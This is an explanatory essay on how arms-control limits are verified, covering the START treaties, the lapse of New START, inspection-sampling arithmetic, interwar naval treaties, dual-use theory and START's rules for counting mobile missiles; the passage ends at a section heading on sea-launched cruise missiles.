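# Verifying Limits on Large and Small Weapons, from START's Bombers to Autonomous Systems

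## What verification is for, and the treaties that relied on it

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that governments can build and keep. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping such an agreement, and judging that evidence. Much of the practical experience of verification between rivals comes from treaties on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States signed with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, from 1972 to 2010. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

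Suppose a treaty allows each side 700 missiles and bombers. Each side needs to know how many the other has. It also needs to know what kind each one is, because limits apply to categories, and two aircraft of the same model may belong to different categories if only one can carry nuclear weapons. Undeclared weapons are the hardest to check for. An inspector who finds all twenty missiles declared at a base has learned nothing directly about whether another is hidden elsewhere. No method can prove that such a missile does not exist, but a good verification system can make hiding one laborious and make it likely that a hidden force big enough to matter would be discovered before it was ready.

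*Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, the Congressional Research Service's catalogue of treaties for the US Congress, also describes monitoring as early warning of attempts to evade an agreement. It adds that monitoring can help even when it catches no one, because planners who know the size and makeup of an opposing force have less to guess at, and wary adversaries may gain some confidence in each other. The catalogue reports critics' objection that, without strict enforcement, one side may keep complying while the other cheats. The objection is fair up to a point, but verification only produces evidence, and what a government does with that evidence is a political question.

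### The four sources of evidence

START I, signed in 1991, had a more expensive and complex monitoring system than New START, so its text is useful for seeing how the parts of such a system work.

Satellites need the least cooperation from the other side. The treaties call a state's own monitoring systems "national technical means" (NTM). These are chiefly reconnaissance satellites, and they work without entering the other side's territory. Under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* text, neither party could interfere with the other's NTM or use concealment that impeded them, though the treaty allowed cover at missile bases and shelters against the weather. A satellite could photograph a silo or a parked bomber, but it could not see through a roof or into the nose of a missile.

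Each side also declared its limited weapons in a shared database, which listed them by category. A separate agreement supplied the coordinates and diagrams of the sites, which neither government could publish without the other's consent. To keep the database current, each party had to notify the other when it moved, converted or destroyed a listed item, flight-tested a missile, or introduced a new type. These notifications went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which kept the two governments in continuous contact, and the receiving side had one hour to acknowledge them. In on-site inspections, each side's inspectors visited the other's facilities, within agreed quotas, and compared what they found with the database.

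Each source of information is of little use alone. If the database lists twenty bombers at an air base and a satellite photographs twenty-two, either a notification accounts for the extra two or the other government has to explain them. To keep a missile secret, a government would have to leave it out of the database, move it only when no satellite was overhead, and store it where inspectors had no right to go. It would have to hide the missile's crew, launcher and spare parts in the same way.

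START I added a more technical kind of data exchange. During a missile test, each side had to broadcast the missile's telemetry, the measurements it transmits in flight, and hand over recordings afterwards. The treaty banned encryption except on at most eleven tests a year. Telemetry helped each side apply the treaty's rules for counting warheads. A reentry vehicle is the casing that carries one warhead back down through the atmosphere. For a new type of missile, the treaty set the warhead count at the largest number of reentry vehicles released in any flight test, subject to a minimum based on the missile's lifting capacity. Simulated releases counted as real ones, and they would have been hard for the other side to detect without telemetry.

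### Why the treaties counted missiles and bombers

A delivery system is the missile, aircraft or other vehicle that carries a weapon to its target. The treaties dealt with three kinds of strategic delivery system, meaning those that can reach the other country's homeland. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based in underground silos or on road or rail launchers. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are carried in tubes on submarines. Heavy bombers, in START's definition, have a range above 8,000 km or are equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

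All of these are large, and a satellite can find most of them. A nuclear warhead is small enough to store in a bunker with others, where a satellite can't count them. So the treaties limited the carriers and the warheads on them, but not stored warheads. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The Aftermath*, and earlier posts, points out that neither START I nor New START required either side to destroy a single warhead. By its figures for 2014, the United States had 1,585 warheads that counted under New START and Russia had 1,512, roughly a third of their military stockpiles of about 4,650 and 4,300. Thousands more warheads were awaiting dismantlement.

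The defence of this arrangement is that a warhead in storage cannot reach a target until a crew loads it onto a missile or bomber, which takes time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, that putting more warheads on its submarines would take many months, and that refilling its empty silos would probably take several years. If both countries loaded everything they could, the two deployed arsenals could nearly double. Arms controllers call a rapid build-up from hidden stocks or reserve capacity "breakout". The parties to the treaties accepted some risk of breakout in exchange for limits that each side could check.

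### From SALT to New START

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Central limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | From 1972, for five years; both sides then agreed to go on observing it | Freeze on launchers: 1,054 on land for the US and 1,618 for the USSR; up to 710 and 950 on submarines |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 |
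| START I | July 1991 | Late 1994 to December 2009 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 attributed warheads |
| START II | 1993 | Never | 3,500 warheads; no land-based missile with more than one |
| Moscow Treaty | May 2002 | From June 2003, until New START superseded it | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012 |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 to February 2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not |

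The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles fly from. SALT I froze the numbers, and because the Soviet numbers were higher, Congress demanded that all future agreements set equal limits. SALT II did that and added bombers to the total. But counting launchers does not limit warheads when a single missile can carry several to separate targets. SALT II did not limit the total number of warheads, though it barred the two sides from adding warheads to existing types of missile and capped new types at ten warheads per ICBM and fourteen per SLBM. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

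START I mostly solved this problem with an attribution rule, which counted every carrier of a given type as holding a fixed number of warheads, whatever it actually held. The total for missiles was the number of each type multiplied by that type's fixed number, then added together. Bombers had their own attribution rules. Of the 6,000 attributed warheads allowed, no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, and no more than 1,100 on mobile ICBMs, which are harder to track than those in silos. The cuts came in three steps over seven years. The ceilings after the first three years were still 2,100 delivery systems and 9,150 warheads, reflecting how large the arsenals were at the start.

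Russia wanted the Moscow Treaty to include definitions, counting rules and elimination rules like those in the START treaties, according to Woolf (2008) in *Nuclear Arms Control*, but the two presidents signed a far less detailed document. START I and its inspection rights remained in force alongside it until 5 December 2009. For the next fourteen months, the Moscow Treaty still set a ceiling, but there were no treaty inspections.

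New START restored verification with a system that the Congressional Research Service, in *The New START Treaty* (2022), calls less costly and complex than START's, though it kept all four sources of evidence. The new treaty stopped attributing a set number of warheads to each type of missile and counted the warheads actually on board, but it counted each bomber as one warhead. The missile count was more accurate, but satellites cannot provide it, so verification relied more on declarations and on the inspectors who checked them. An additional ceiling of 800, which included launchers and bombers not in service, was meant to limit breakout. Both sides met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, and in 2021 they used the treaty's only extension, which kept it in force until February 2026.

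### How New START's verification ended

Inspections stopped first, in 2020, when the two governments halted them by mutual agreement because of COVID-19, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. They never restarted. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia declined to host inspectors, send its own, or join the treaty's consultations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

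In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Data exchanges, notifications and telemetry stopped. Washington called the suspension unlawful. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the United States began withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors. After that, the two countries had only satellites to monitor each other's forces.

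Russia promised to stay within the limits, and the next three years became an unplanned test of how well satellites and other intelligence could check that promise. They worked fairly well. The Federation of American Scientists quotes successive State Department reports that found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. The 2024 report was less reassuring, concluding that Russia had probably stayed near the warhead ceiling for most of that year and might have gone slightly over it for some of the time. The uncertainty is all about warheads, as one would expect, because adding a few to existing missiles changes very little that anyone can photograph.

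In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for one more year after it expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired with no agreement in place. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down. Moscow says Washington never answered, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). US officials have denied press reports of a six-month handshake deal to stay within the limits.

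Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, doubted that such a deal would have been worth much. They objected that the offer kept the numerical limits but dropped the definitions and verification that gave them meaning. A submarine could come into port and leave with more warheads without the other side knowing. The two sides would also have no agreed definition of what counts. Lewis and Stein cited Russia's Oreshnik missile, which Moscow can treat as intercontinental or intermediate-range, whichever suits it.

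At the end of September 2026, DeCamp reported no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is fairly good evidence about launchers but weak evidence about warheads, since a modest increase in warheads would probably leave no sign. The satellites have also lost some legal protection, because New START's ban on interfering with them expired with the treaty. The Congressional Research Service raised this concern in *Extension of New START Central Limits* shortly before the treaty expired.

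### Where talks stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and Russia are not negotiating new limits, either with each other or with China included. The Trump administration wants a treaty that covers China. China has consistently refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too.

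The closest thing to progress came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first three-way summit of its kind. The last of the four points in their declaration, which Xinhua published in *Full text* (2026), reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It contains no limits or timetable. Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), noted an omission that might matter: Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it will take part in arms control. This is weak evidence of a change in China's position, since Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had responded to his requests by asking whether he would give up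 2,000 weapons.

Russia lowered expectations within a day. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to talk of starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or in a three-way format. He added that the leaders' talks might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant's *Рябков*, 2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman had said such talks should have begun "yesterday".

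If talks do begin, they may lead to an agreement without on-site inspections. The Federation of American Scientists finds it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases any time soon. One of its researchers has co-written a proposal for an agreement that governments would verify with national and commercial satellites. The agreement would cover fixed and mobile missile launchers and heavy bombers.

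## Choosing what to limit: why a few large weapons are easier to count

An agreement without inspectors can only limit weapons that each side can count from outside. Heavy bombers suit such an agreement for several reasons, usually lumped together as their being large and few. These advantages don't always occur together, and the small number is probably the least important of them.

### What makes a weapon countable

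The most obvious advantage is size. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied monitoring while the two sides were still negotiating START. Its *Verification Technologies* (1990) describes heavy bombers as "large, distinctive, and observable". The American B-1B is about 46 metres long, with a wingspan of about 41 metres. It has a large signature, meaning that sensors can pick up a lot, from its outline to the heat of its engines.

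A bomber also depends on fixed sites. It is built in a large assembly hall, and once in service it needs crews, a long runway, maintenance buildings and guarded storage for its nuclear weapons. The sites can't move, so satellite operators know where to look.

Missile submarines show that fixed bases can matter more for counting than being easy to see. A submarine on patrol is very hard to find, which is much of the reason for having one. The other side would need to know its current location to attack it, but can count it after seeing it at any point in its life. That is easy because submarines are built in large shipyards and keep returning to port. OTA considered such vessels impossible to conceal, and noted that the Soviet Union normally had a high percentage of them in port.

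Slow production gives the other side more time to notice a violation. If a plant takes years to build each weapon, satellites and spies have years to spot an illegal one, and a government that learns of it halfway through can respond before the weapon is finished.

The military value of each additional weapon affects verification in opposing ways. A single hidden bomber adds real striking power, so the other side must not miss many. A government would need to hide thousands of small drones to gain much. That gives it more to hide, but it could also lose a few without much harm.

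Verification also depends on the treaty database, because without a list to compare it with, a photograph of a bomber proves only that the country has bombers.

A weapon may have some of these advantages at one stage of its life but not at another, so negotiators have some choice about what to limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare two ways of restricting nuclear weapons. The plants that produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb's core, are typically large, few and slow. Making that material into a weapon is a smaller and quicker job, which a state could disguise as conventional explosives testing at a military base. A ban on producing the material therefore needs less intrusive monitoring than a ban on making it into weapons.

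### Sampling a declared list

To see whether large numbers alone make limits harder to verify, suppose one treaty covers 60 bombers and another covers 60,000 small drones. In both cases the owner has declared every weapon, but 10% of the weapons break a rule, perhaps by carrying forbidden equipment. Inspectors choose weapons at random and recognise every violation they see. They want a 95% chance of finding at least one weapon that breaks the rule.

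Six of the 60 bombers are violators. The inspectors miss all six only if every aircraft they choose is one of the 54 legal ones. The chance that the first is legal is 54/60. If it is, the chance that the second is also legal is 53/59, and so on. Multiplying these fractions together for a sample of m aircraft gives C(54, m) / C(60, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance of finding at least one violator is what remains:

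1 − C(54, m) / C(60, m)

With 22 inspections this comes to 94.5%, and with 23 it comes to 95.4%. So the inspectors need to examine 23 bombers.

With 60,000 drones, taking a few out of the pool hardly changes the proportions. Each drone the inspectors choose has a 90% chance of being legal, so the chance of finding at least one violator among m drones is very nearly:

1 − 0.9^m

This gives 94.8% for 28 drones and 95.3% for 29. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US government's food safety inspectorate (FSIS), is based on the same formula.

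The drone list is a thousand times longer than the bomber list, but it requires only six more inspections. Inspectors examine 38% of the bombers and about 0.05% of the drones. The 95% target is close to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants and aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95% for the most sensitive material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

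The share of violators matters far more than the length of the list. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) generalizes the bomber formula and works through some cases. If auditors open each item with a probability of 10%, they will almost certainly catch at least one of fifty bad items, but they have only a 10% chance of catching a bad item if there is only one.

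This is a serious weakness when a single weapon matters. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, modelled a search for nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. Inspecting a random tenth of the satellites gave only a 37% chance of finding at least one of five hidden warheads. Inspections that never missed a warhead would raise this to only about 41%, because the sample would usually include none of the five satellites carrying them.

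Inspectors would have to examine 57 of 60 bombers to have a 95% chance of finding a single illegal one. They would have to examine 57,000 of 60,000 drones to have the same chance of finding one illegal drone, but hardly any government would care about one drone. Drones matter only in large numbers, so a cheat would have to break the rules on a scale that sampling is good at detecting.

The arithmetic also assumes that the inspectors draw from the whole declared force. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) warned that a cheat might tamper with the pool before the inspectors sample it. An air force could do this by sending its illegal bombers away on exercises whenever inspectors arrived. Drones are difficult to sample even if nobody cheats, because someone has to find each drone the inspectors pick from the list. Soldiers move small drones around and lose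 many of them, so keeping the list accurate could be harder than checking it.

### Weapons missing from the list

Sampling cannot reveal weapons that the owner never declared. If the owner of the 60 listed bombers has six more elsewhere, inspectors could examine every aircraft on the list and find none of the six. Good inspections may even encourage owners to hide weapons, by making it too risky to break the rules with declared ones. OTA expected frequent and thorough inspections to drive cheating away from declared sites, but it saw a benefit, because the cheat would then have to build a second, secret set of facilities, which satellites might find.

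The size of that burden depends on the weapon. Six extra bombers, a 10% excess, need a runway, hangars and other support. A 10% excess of drones is 6,000. Assuming each takes up 0.1 cubic metres when packed, they would fill 600 cubic metres. A 40-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres, so the drones would just fit in nine containers, which an ordinary warehouse could hold.

The monitoring side does get more than one chance to find them. Say it takes m independent looks, by satellite or some other means, and each look has a probability p of exposing the hidden force. The chance that every look fails is (1 − p)^m, so the chance of at least one success is:

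1 − (1 − p)^m

The values of p here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If p is 0.2 for the bombers and 0.005 for the drones, twelve monthly looks give a 93% chance of finding the bombers and a 6% chance of finding the drones. To reach 95%, the monitoring side would need 14 monthly looks for the bombers and 598, or almost fifty years of looks, for the drones.

The formula also shows that slow production makes detection more likely. If the owner could get the six bombers ready in three months instead of a year, the monitoring side would have three looks before they were usable, and its chance of finding them in time would fall from 93% to 49%.

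These figures are probably too high for both weapons, because real looks are not independent. A roof that hides a weapon from one satellite pass will hide it from the next. More passes help only if something changes, such as a door left open or a truck arriving.

Large numbers make cheating riskier in one way, because someone has to make, move and pay for each of those 6,000 drones. If each drone independently had a 1-in-2,000 chance of exposing the scheme, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. This is a reason to watch factories and suppliers. Large numbers help inspectors much less once the drones are in storage, since anyone who finds one of nine containers behind the same locked door will find them all.

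A complete list is also more useful for bombers than for drones, because satellites can photograph all 60 bombers, but nobody can photograph 60,000 drones at once. Someone who finds a drone can tell whether it was declared only by reading its serial number and trusting that the number is genuine.

### How much detection is enough

Whether a 93% or a 6% chance of detection is good enough depends largely on what the hidden weapons could do and how quickly the other side could respond. American officials developed a standard for this in the 1970s, while negotiating the SALT agreements. They considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

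By this standard, the six hidden bombers might not matter much. START's negotiators planned to let the United States equip each bomber for up to 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, so six bombers could carry 120, or 2% of START's ceiling of 6,000 warheads. *Verifying START*, from the Arms Control Association, argued more generally that both sides would keep such large retaliatory forces that only large-scale cheating would be militarily significant, and that such cheating would be easy to detect.

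The argument weakens as limits fall. If a treaty allowed each side only 200 warheads, 120 hidden ones would be alarming. OTA made the same point about possible successors to START, under which fairly small violations could matter much more. A complete ban is even harder to verify, because even a few hidden weapons could change the balance of power.

The standard also depends on how quickly hidden weapons could be used. Hidden bombers are of little use without trained crews and working bases, so a government that finds them late may still have time to react. Stored drones could be ready almost as soon as someone opens the containers, so adequate monitoring would have to find them earlier, probably during production.

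Nobody can calculate what counts as militarily significant, so the judgment is partly political. The Reagan administration thought the 1970s standard was too lax. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union might break treaties even when it gained nothing militarily, and that letting it do so would hurt the United States politically. They wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect violations that called only for a political response.

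In practice the two standards differed little. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, testified in 1988 in support of the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. He promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States detecting some sign of it.

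How much verification a government wants also depends on how much it expects the other side to cheat. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the Moscow Treaty of 2002 needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. Citing a classified document, The Washington Times (2010) reported that the State Department had judged in 2010 that Russian cheating on New START would not be significant, given the size of US nuclear forces. The senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked why the United States had spent so much time and money negotiating a treaty that it expected Moscow to violate.

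Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty about an adversary can make agreements with intrusive monitoring more likely. A government that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. If political change in the rival country makes the government less sure, an agreement may be worth the risk, but only with enough monitoring to guard against being wrong. On this account, limits on the same weapon could need very different amounts of verification under different leaders.

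The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank critical of New START's verification, argues that a treaty that included China and covered smaller, mobile and easily hidden nuclear weapons would need more demanding verification than New START had (NIPP 2021). But these are the weapons for which any standard is hardest to meet. In the 1980s Krass, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, saw a danger that the ability to hide weapons would outstrip the ability to find them. If it does, states that insist on a high standard may get no limits at all, and those that accept a low one will have to live with a hidden force of unknown size. OTA concluded that there is no objective answer to how much verification is enough.

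### Battleships without inspectors

The naval treaties between the world wars show how much countries can limit without inspectors. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited capital ships, the largest warships, along with smaller kinds. They capped total tonnage, the size of individual ships and the calibre of their guns. Neither treaty gave anyone the right to inspect a ship or a dockyard.

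Nobody thought inspection was necessary to verify the number of capital ships. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty as saying that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. American and French officials agreed. Shipyards built these vessels largely in the open and took years over each one, so spies and newspapers could follow the work, and rivals had time to respond by starting to build their own. Competition in large warships remained muted until the mid-1930s.

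For tonnage, however, the Admiralty accepted that espionage would miss a small excess but expected to notice a large one. It seems to have been too confident. The interwar agreements provided no reliable way to check tonnage, and Japan and Germany built ships well above their allowances (Arms Control Association, 2010). The Association also blames the other parties for lacking the resolve to enforce the limits.

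A limit on the number of weapons may need different evidence from a limit on their characteristics, even when both apply to the same weapon. No navy could have hidden an extra battleship, but the size of a declared one was hard to check without going aboard. Inspectors could check declared drones quite easily, but undeclared drones would be hard to find.

The same governments also discussed limits on air and land forces, but agreed on none. Aircraft were fairly large and needed airfields, but factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, and governments worried that airliners could become bombers. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because no one could verify where the civilian industry ended and the military one began. On land, a country with conscription could quickly expand its army with men who had already trained. Inspectors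 might have been able to check such limits, as Allied supervisors did in Germany after the First World War, but Britain feared what they would learn about its weaknesses.

### Telling military from civilian

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer a general theory that helps explain why warships were easier to limit than aircraft. Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and they argue that two variables determine how much this complicates arms control.

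Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It is high when the military version looks different, its makers use different methods, armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and converting a civilian version takes a long time. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies tend to spread and become highly integrated.

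When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to look more closely. When integration is high, letting them do so is risky, because they may also learn about weapons and industries outside the treaty. Combining the two variables gives four groups:

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology: best prospects for agreement | Nuclear technology, early long-range rockets: agreement possible if inspectors can get close |
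| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft, artillery, cruise missiles: agreement possible with restricted inspections or none | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed groups over time. Long-range rockets are one of the clearest examples. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The United States therefore wanted inspectors at both missile and space sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the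 SALT agreements followed.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the change in the rockets, but Vaynman's 2019 paper with Coe attributed it to better satellites. Both changes were probably necessary, because satellites had to be good enough to photograph a silo, and the silo had to show that the rocket inside was a missile.

Limits on space weapons, by contrast, became harder to verify. In the 1960s, American intelligence was confident that it could spot Soviet nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned them without any provisions for verification. Over the next decade, engineers developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. The two governments held three unsuccessful rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US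 Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. By then armed forces and many businesses depended on satellites, so close inspection would have revealed too much.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Yet most countries accept IAEA inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because nuclear plants are isolated from everything else. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials objected to inspections in 1967, they feared industrial espionage, but only in the nuclear industry.

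Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for the theory, which is impressive, but they did the rating themselves and some of it looks generous. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone. The listed outcome is that there were no agreements, with no sign that anyone tried to reach one. The case studies are better evidence than the total, because in several of them officials gave the reasons the theory predicts.

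They expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too. An outsider would need access to an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and governments would fear revealing too much about everything else that used similar software. For such technologies, they suggest limiting what states do instead of what states own. The drawback is that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

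The theory is less helpful for counting weapons. Distinguishability concerns whether an observer can recognise a weapon as military, not whether anyone can find every one. Machine guns are easy to distinguish, but satellites cannot count how many a country has. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge part of this problem. They also rate cruise missiles and armoured vehicles as easy to distinguish, but note that states often needed inspections to verify limits on such weapons because they were small or mobile.

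## Making small and mobile missiles countable

START's negotiators also had to deal with missiles that trucks, trains and ships could carry out of sight. They wrote rules to make ICBMs on trucks and trains countable, as ICBMs in silos already were. They could not agree on rules for nuclear cruise missiles on ships and settled for a political promise.

### Hunting for Scuds

The Gulf War of early 1991 showed how hard mobile launchers are to find. Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, from vehicles that could then drive away. An American-led coalition tried to destroy those vehicles from the air. It flew 2,493 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Sixteen months after the war, a Pentagon spokesman admitted that the department still had no satisfactory count of the mobile launchers destroyed.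 The magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* quotes an American officer, Captain Ritter, who judged that the campaign had not effectively stopped the launches.

One fighter squadron's history, which the Pentagon declassified and posted on its GulfLINK website (1996), describes the problem as pilots saw it. Launcher crews mostly hid by day, came out at night to fire, and then moved as fast as they could. Pilots often bombed map coordinates and could not tell whether they had hit a launcher unless something on the ground blew up afterwards. On 2 February two pilots bombed a radar return in bad weather and saw an explosion, but never saw a launcher. The history credits them with destroying the Scud site, based on a CNN report.

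The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) concluded from imagery and some gun-camera film that many of the launchers reported destroyed were actually other vehicles that looked like them. Iraq also used decoys. The agency's analysts did fairly well at working out where to look. They knew roughly how far the modified Scuds could fly, so they drew arcs 580 to 620 km from the likely targets, and by the end of the first week they could see that Iraq was firing from a small number of areas. But those areas were still too large for aircraft to search effectively.

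The hunt may still have slowed the launches. After the second week, Iraq launched only about four missiles a week from its western desert. The agency did not treat the drop as conclusive, because its baseline was Iraq's launch rate in 1988, when Iraq was fighting Iran and had different aims.

As with submarines, counting launchers is easier than attacking them, because a treaty monitor does not need to know where each one is at any moment. A treaty also makes decoys less attractive, since a convincing fake might count against its owner's limit. Lookalike vehicles and large search areas would still make counting harder, but START had rules for both. For example, training launchers had to look different enough from real launchers and other road vehicles for satellites to tell them apart.

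### START's substitutes for a silo

A silo is fairly easy to monitor even without special rules, because it stays in one place, it holds one missile, and satellites can watch a crew dig it. Under START, a silo counted once the hole was finished and the concrete poured, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first.

START had a separate set of rules for mobile missile launchers because their mobility made it difficult to verify how many were deployed, according to the US government's official commentary on the treaty, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. The United States had no road-mobile ICBMs, so the rules for truck-mounted launchers applied in practice to the Soviet Union.

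Each road-mobile launcher had to be based in a "restricted area" of at most 5 square kilometres. An area could hold no more than ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. Its shelters could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there, so the other side could count the shelters in satellite images to find the maximum number of launchers inside. Each side could also ask the other to move some launchers into the open, where its satellites could see them, as it could with bombers.

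**Limits on movement.** Every restricted area lay inside a "deployment area" of at most 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England. Crews could drive launchers around it for training or maintenance without any notification. The treaty allowed this, and even let crews conceal launchers there, because a launcher is harder to attack if nobody knows where it is. Each deployment area could contain only one base, so the monitoring side knew which base a launcher belonged to but not where the launcher was on a given day.

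A launcher could leave the deployment area only to relocate to another declared site or to disperse in a crisis. The owner had to announce the beginning and end of each relocation and complete it within 25 days. At most 15% of the road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, could be outside restricted areas for relocation at once. Without such a limit, an owner could have claimed that almost any surplus launcher was in transit.

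Missile trains could travel anywhere on the rail network during routine movements, so START instead limited each side to seven rail garrisons, each with no more than five parking sites and two entrances. The trains also had to follow a standard layout that made them easier to identify, and no more than half of the rail launchers could be out on routine movements at once.

Satellites can photograph a silo under construction but not the missiles being built inside a factory. START gave each side the right to keep permanent monitors at the other's mobile ICBM plants at Votkinsk in Russia, Pavlograd in Ukraine, and Promontory in Utah. The monitors counted missiles as they left the factory. If they knew how many missiles a country had at the start, they could add the number produced and subtract the number test-fired or destroyed to calculate how many should be left.

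The arithmetic had two weak points. The monitors had not seen the missiles that left the plants before monitoring began, so the starting figure depended on the owner's declaration. A country might also assemble missiles somewhere else. To make that harder, START restricted where the solid-fuel motors for their first stages could be. Finding even one of these motors in the wrong place would have proved a violation. Inspectors could also check for secret assembly at three listed plants in each country, but these visits counted toward the same quota of fifteen a year as inspections to check declared data.

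Silos can be told apart by their coordinates, but two missiles of the same type look alike. Every mobile ICBM therefore had to carry a unique identifier, a production serial number that the owner applied using its own technology. Inspectors could then compare the missile in front of them with its record. An owner could have copied a legal missile's number onto a secret one, but inspectors who saw both missiles would have noticed the duplicate number.

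**Limits on spares.** START set no overall limit on spare silo missiles, because they are of little use without an empty silo and satellites can count silos. A spare mobile missile needs only a launch vehicle, so START limited each side to 250 spare mobile missiles and 110 spare mobile launchers. With a few exceptions, factories and storage sites for mobile missiles had to be at least 100 km from the areas where launchers of that type operated, so that crews could not reload quickly.

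Twice in any two-year period, either side could send its mobile launchers out of their bases on an exercise of up to 30 days. Inspections of those bases stopped until the exercise ended. The other side could then visit up to 40% of the bases involved and check that the launchers present, plus any still away, did not exceed the declared number.

The sampling formula for bombers shows roughly what this was worth. Suppose ten bases take part and three of them come back with an extra launcher. Inspectors who visit four bases at random have an 83% chance of including at least one of the three:

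1 − C(7, 4) / C(10, 4) = 1 − 35/210

If only one base has an extra launcher, the chance is 40%. Both figures assume that the extra launcher is at the base during the inspection, but a country that cheated carefully would leave it in the forest.

START limited each side to 1,100 warheads on all its mobile ICBMs. Even with all these rules, the count of mobile missiles was less certain than the count of silos, and the cap limited how many warheads depended on it. START allowed at most ten warheads on one missile, so the cap permitted from 110 to 1,100 launchers, depending on the missile type. Neither side was above the cap when they signed, so it limited growth without requiring cuts.

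The system also depended on calm relations. In a crisis, either government could declare an "operational dispersal" of its whole strategic force, for any length of time, and suspend inspections, displays and nearly all notifications. The two sides agreed that this would be rare. Only the monitors at the factory gates had to be allowed to stay, so their count was the most durable, but it covered new missiles and not the locations of existing ones.

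### Cruise missiles at sea

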